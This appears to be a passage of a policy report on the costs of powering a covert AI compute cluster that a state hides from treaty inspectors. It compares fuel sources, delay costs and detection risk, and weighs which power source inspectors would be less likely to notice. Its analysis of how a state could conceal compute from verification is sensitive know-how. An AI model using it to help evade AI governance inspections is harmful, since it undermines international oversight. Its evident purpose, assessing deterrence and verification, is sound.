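A state that gives up after three years has to write off its chips as well as its power plant, so the three-year figures are less alarming than they look. At $5 million per megawatt, the plant costs an eighth as much as the cluster, whether the project lasts three years or five. In a longer project, the state would replace the chips and keep the generators, so the plant's share of the cost would fall.

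Interest matters most for reactors. A government can usually borrow for less than 8%. In Lazard's estimates, the average cost of new US nuclear power falls from $215 to $130 per MWh when the cost of capital drops from 7.7% to 4.2%. The cost of combined-cycle gas power falls only from $90 to $74.

If the state resold the engines after five years for half what it paid, their capital cost would fall from $67 to about $44 per MWh. This would save $20 million a year, or 2% of the cluster's yearly cost. The half-price figure is a guess, and the resale price could be lower if an agreement closed many data centers and their owners all sold generators at once.

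RaboResearch expects engines and aeroderivatives to keep some value for reuse, but considers heavy-duty plants hard to redeploy. A government could also move its engines to a public power station, so it wouldn't have to explain them to a buyer. Dams and reactors can't be moved, but either could supply a nearby town for decades after the cluster closed. In that case the 20-year cost is the fairer one to use.

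### What a year of waiting costs

Companies pay for private power to start sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the value of starting earlier with a financial model of a 100 MW data center in the United States. The modeled site rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips, initially at $10 an hour, and is worth about $10 billion over its life.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
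| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Turbine price doubles | $168 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

The model rests on many uncertain assumptions, and its authors trust the ranking more than any single figure. The turbine result applies only to a site that uses its own generators until it is connected to the grid.

Most of the loss from a delay is interest. The site still earns its revenue, but a year later, and the model discounts future money at about 6% a year:

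*$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) = $566 million*

That is close to the model's $543 million. Huang estimates that a three-month delay pushes back $10 billion of revenue at a gigawatt site, or $1 billion for 100 MW. His figure is much higher because it counts all the delayed revenue, even though the owner still collects most of its value.

A covert cluster has no customers, so neither figure applies to it. It loses the use of its chips while it waits. If a state has diverted $4 billion of hardware and the power arrives a year late, it loses at least a year's interest, about $320 million. If the chips also go out of date in storage as fast as they would in use, it loses the full yearly charge of $1.0 billion. The loss would be nearer the low end if the agreement also slowed the development of better chips, because the stored ones would stay competitive for longer.

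Both amounts are more than the extra $225 million that a year of diesel power costs compared with grid power. A state with idle chips would therefore save money by starting on diesel and switching to something cheaper later, even if the chips earned no revenue.

It could also avoid the wait by ordering gas engines before the agreement, while private plants are still an ordinary purchase. Leaving the $236 million engine plant unused for a year would cost about $19 million in interest. A dam or a reactor would have to be started four or five years early.

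How much a year's delay matters also depends on the project's purpose. A state that wants one forbidden training run can do it in ten hours and can probably wait. In a race against another state that is also cheating, a year could decide the outcome, and an interest rate doesn't measure that loss. If the other state has really stopped, the cheater loses little by finishing a year late, unless the extra year gives inspectors time to find the project.

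### Comparing money with the risk of discovery

If getting caught meant losing a new $4 billion cluster, each extra percentage point of detection risk would add $40 million to the state's expected losses, and more if sanctions or retaliation followed. Gas engines cost $18 million a year more than the grid, which is less than the expected loss from half a percentage point of extra risk. The cost of electricity should therefore barely affect the choice between them. A cheating state would pick whichever source inspectors were less likely to notice.

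Diesel costs $207 million a year more than gas engines running on cheap gas. It would still be the better choice if the extra pipeline work for gas raised the chance of discovery by more than about five percentage points a year. If the diesel tankers were the bigger risk, diesel would be both more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

Private power also increases the number of people who know about the site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that gigawatt sites employ thousands of construction workers from several organizations, and that vetting them all is hard. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the power plant can account for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce on a gigawatt campus, so leaving the grid could increase the number of builders by a quarter to a third. Moving mechanical and electrical work into a factory cuts labor on site by about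 63%, but the factory's workers then also have to keep the secret.

Interruptions in the fuel supply can also cost more than the fuel. A day without power wastes about $2.7 million of hardware, while a day's diesel costs about $0.7 million. A 30-day diesel reserve, at $20 million, would pay for itself if it prevented eight days of outage over the life of the project.

### When the power bill starts to matter

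The conclusion that money is a weak deterrent depends on the hardware being expensive. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the power bill as a share of the cluster's annual cost.

| Case | Cluster cost per year | Gas engines on cheap gas | Diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $1.0 billion | 9% | 30% |
| Fuel price doubles | $1.0 billion | 12% | 55% |
| Project lasts three years | $1.55 billion | 8% | 21% |
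| Cluster at half price | $0.5 billion | 19% | 60% |
| Cluster at a quarter of the price | $0.25 billion | 37% | 120% |

The size of the site makes little difference to these shares. A 10 MW cluster costs about a tenth as much as the reference cluster and uses a tenth of the power, and a 500 MW cluster costs five times as much and uses five times the power. Fuel traffic does change with size.

More efficient chips would reduce both the cost of power and the number of diesel deliveries. If a state hid 500,000 H100s, the site would draw about 750 MW, and gas power would cost about $700 million a year. Chips four years newer with the same total computing power would draw 230 MW, assuming the slower rate of efficiency improvement, and gas power would cost about $210 million a year. If the site ran on diesel, it would need 126 to 158 tankers a day with the H100s and 39 to 48 with the newer chips.

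Power could also cost more than hardware if the chips were old. An H100 uses about 13 MWh a year, including its share of the site's cooling and networking, so running it on diesel would cost about $4,500 a year. A new H100 and its share of the building cost $11,250 a year over four years. If a secondhand H100 in a converted warehouse cost a quarter of that, about $2,800 a year, the diesel would cost more. Secondhand prices could fall that far if an agreement left many owners with chips they could no longer use. Smuggled chips, however, probably sell for more than the list price, which would make power a smaller share of the total cost.

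Cost is a much stronger deterrent for a poor state that imports its fuel. The reference cluster would burn about $245 million of diesel a year at $4 a gallon, and foreign suppliers would want payment in hard currency. Afghanistan's Tarakhil plant could not afford a bill of that size.

The fuel bill could also rise sharply without warning. US retail diesel averaged about $3.70 a gallon in 2025, according to Land Line, and at the record price of September 2026 the cluster's fuel would cost $400 million a year. Reuters' *US diesel prices fall below $6 a gallon* (2026) reports that the US government responded to the high prices with an $8 billion program to help farmers buy fuel. A poor government could not afford both a program like that and fuel for a secret cluster.

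Few governments in that position could buy $4 billion of chips. If an ally supplied them, power would be the main running cost, unless the government had spare hydropower, as Bhutan or Laos might. Without it, the government would depend on its fuel suppliers every day, and any of them could shut down the cluster by stopping deliveries.
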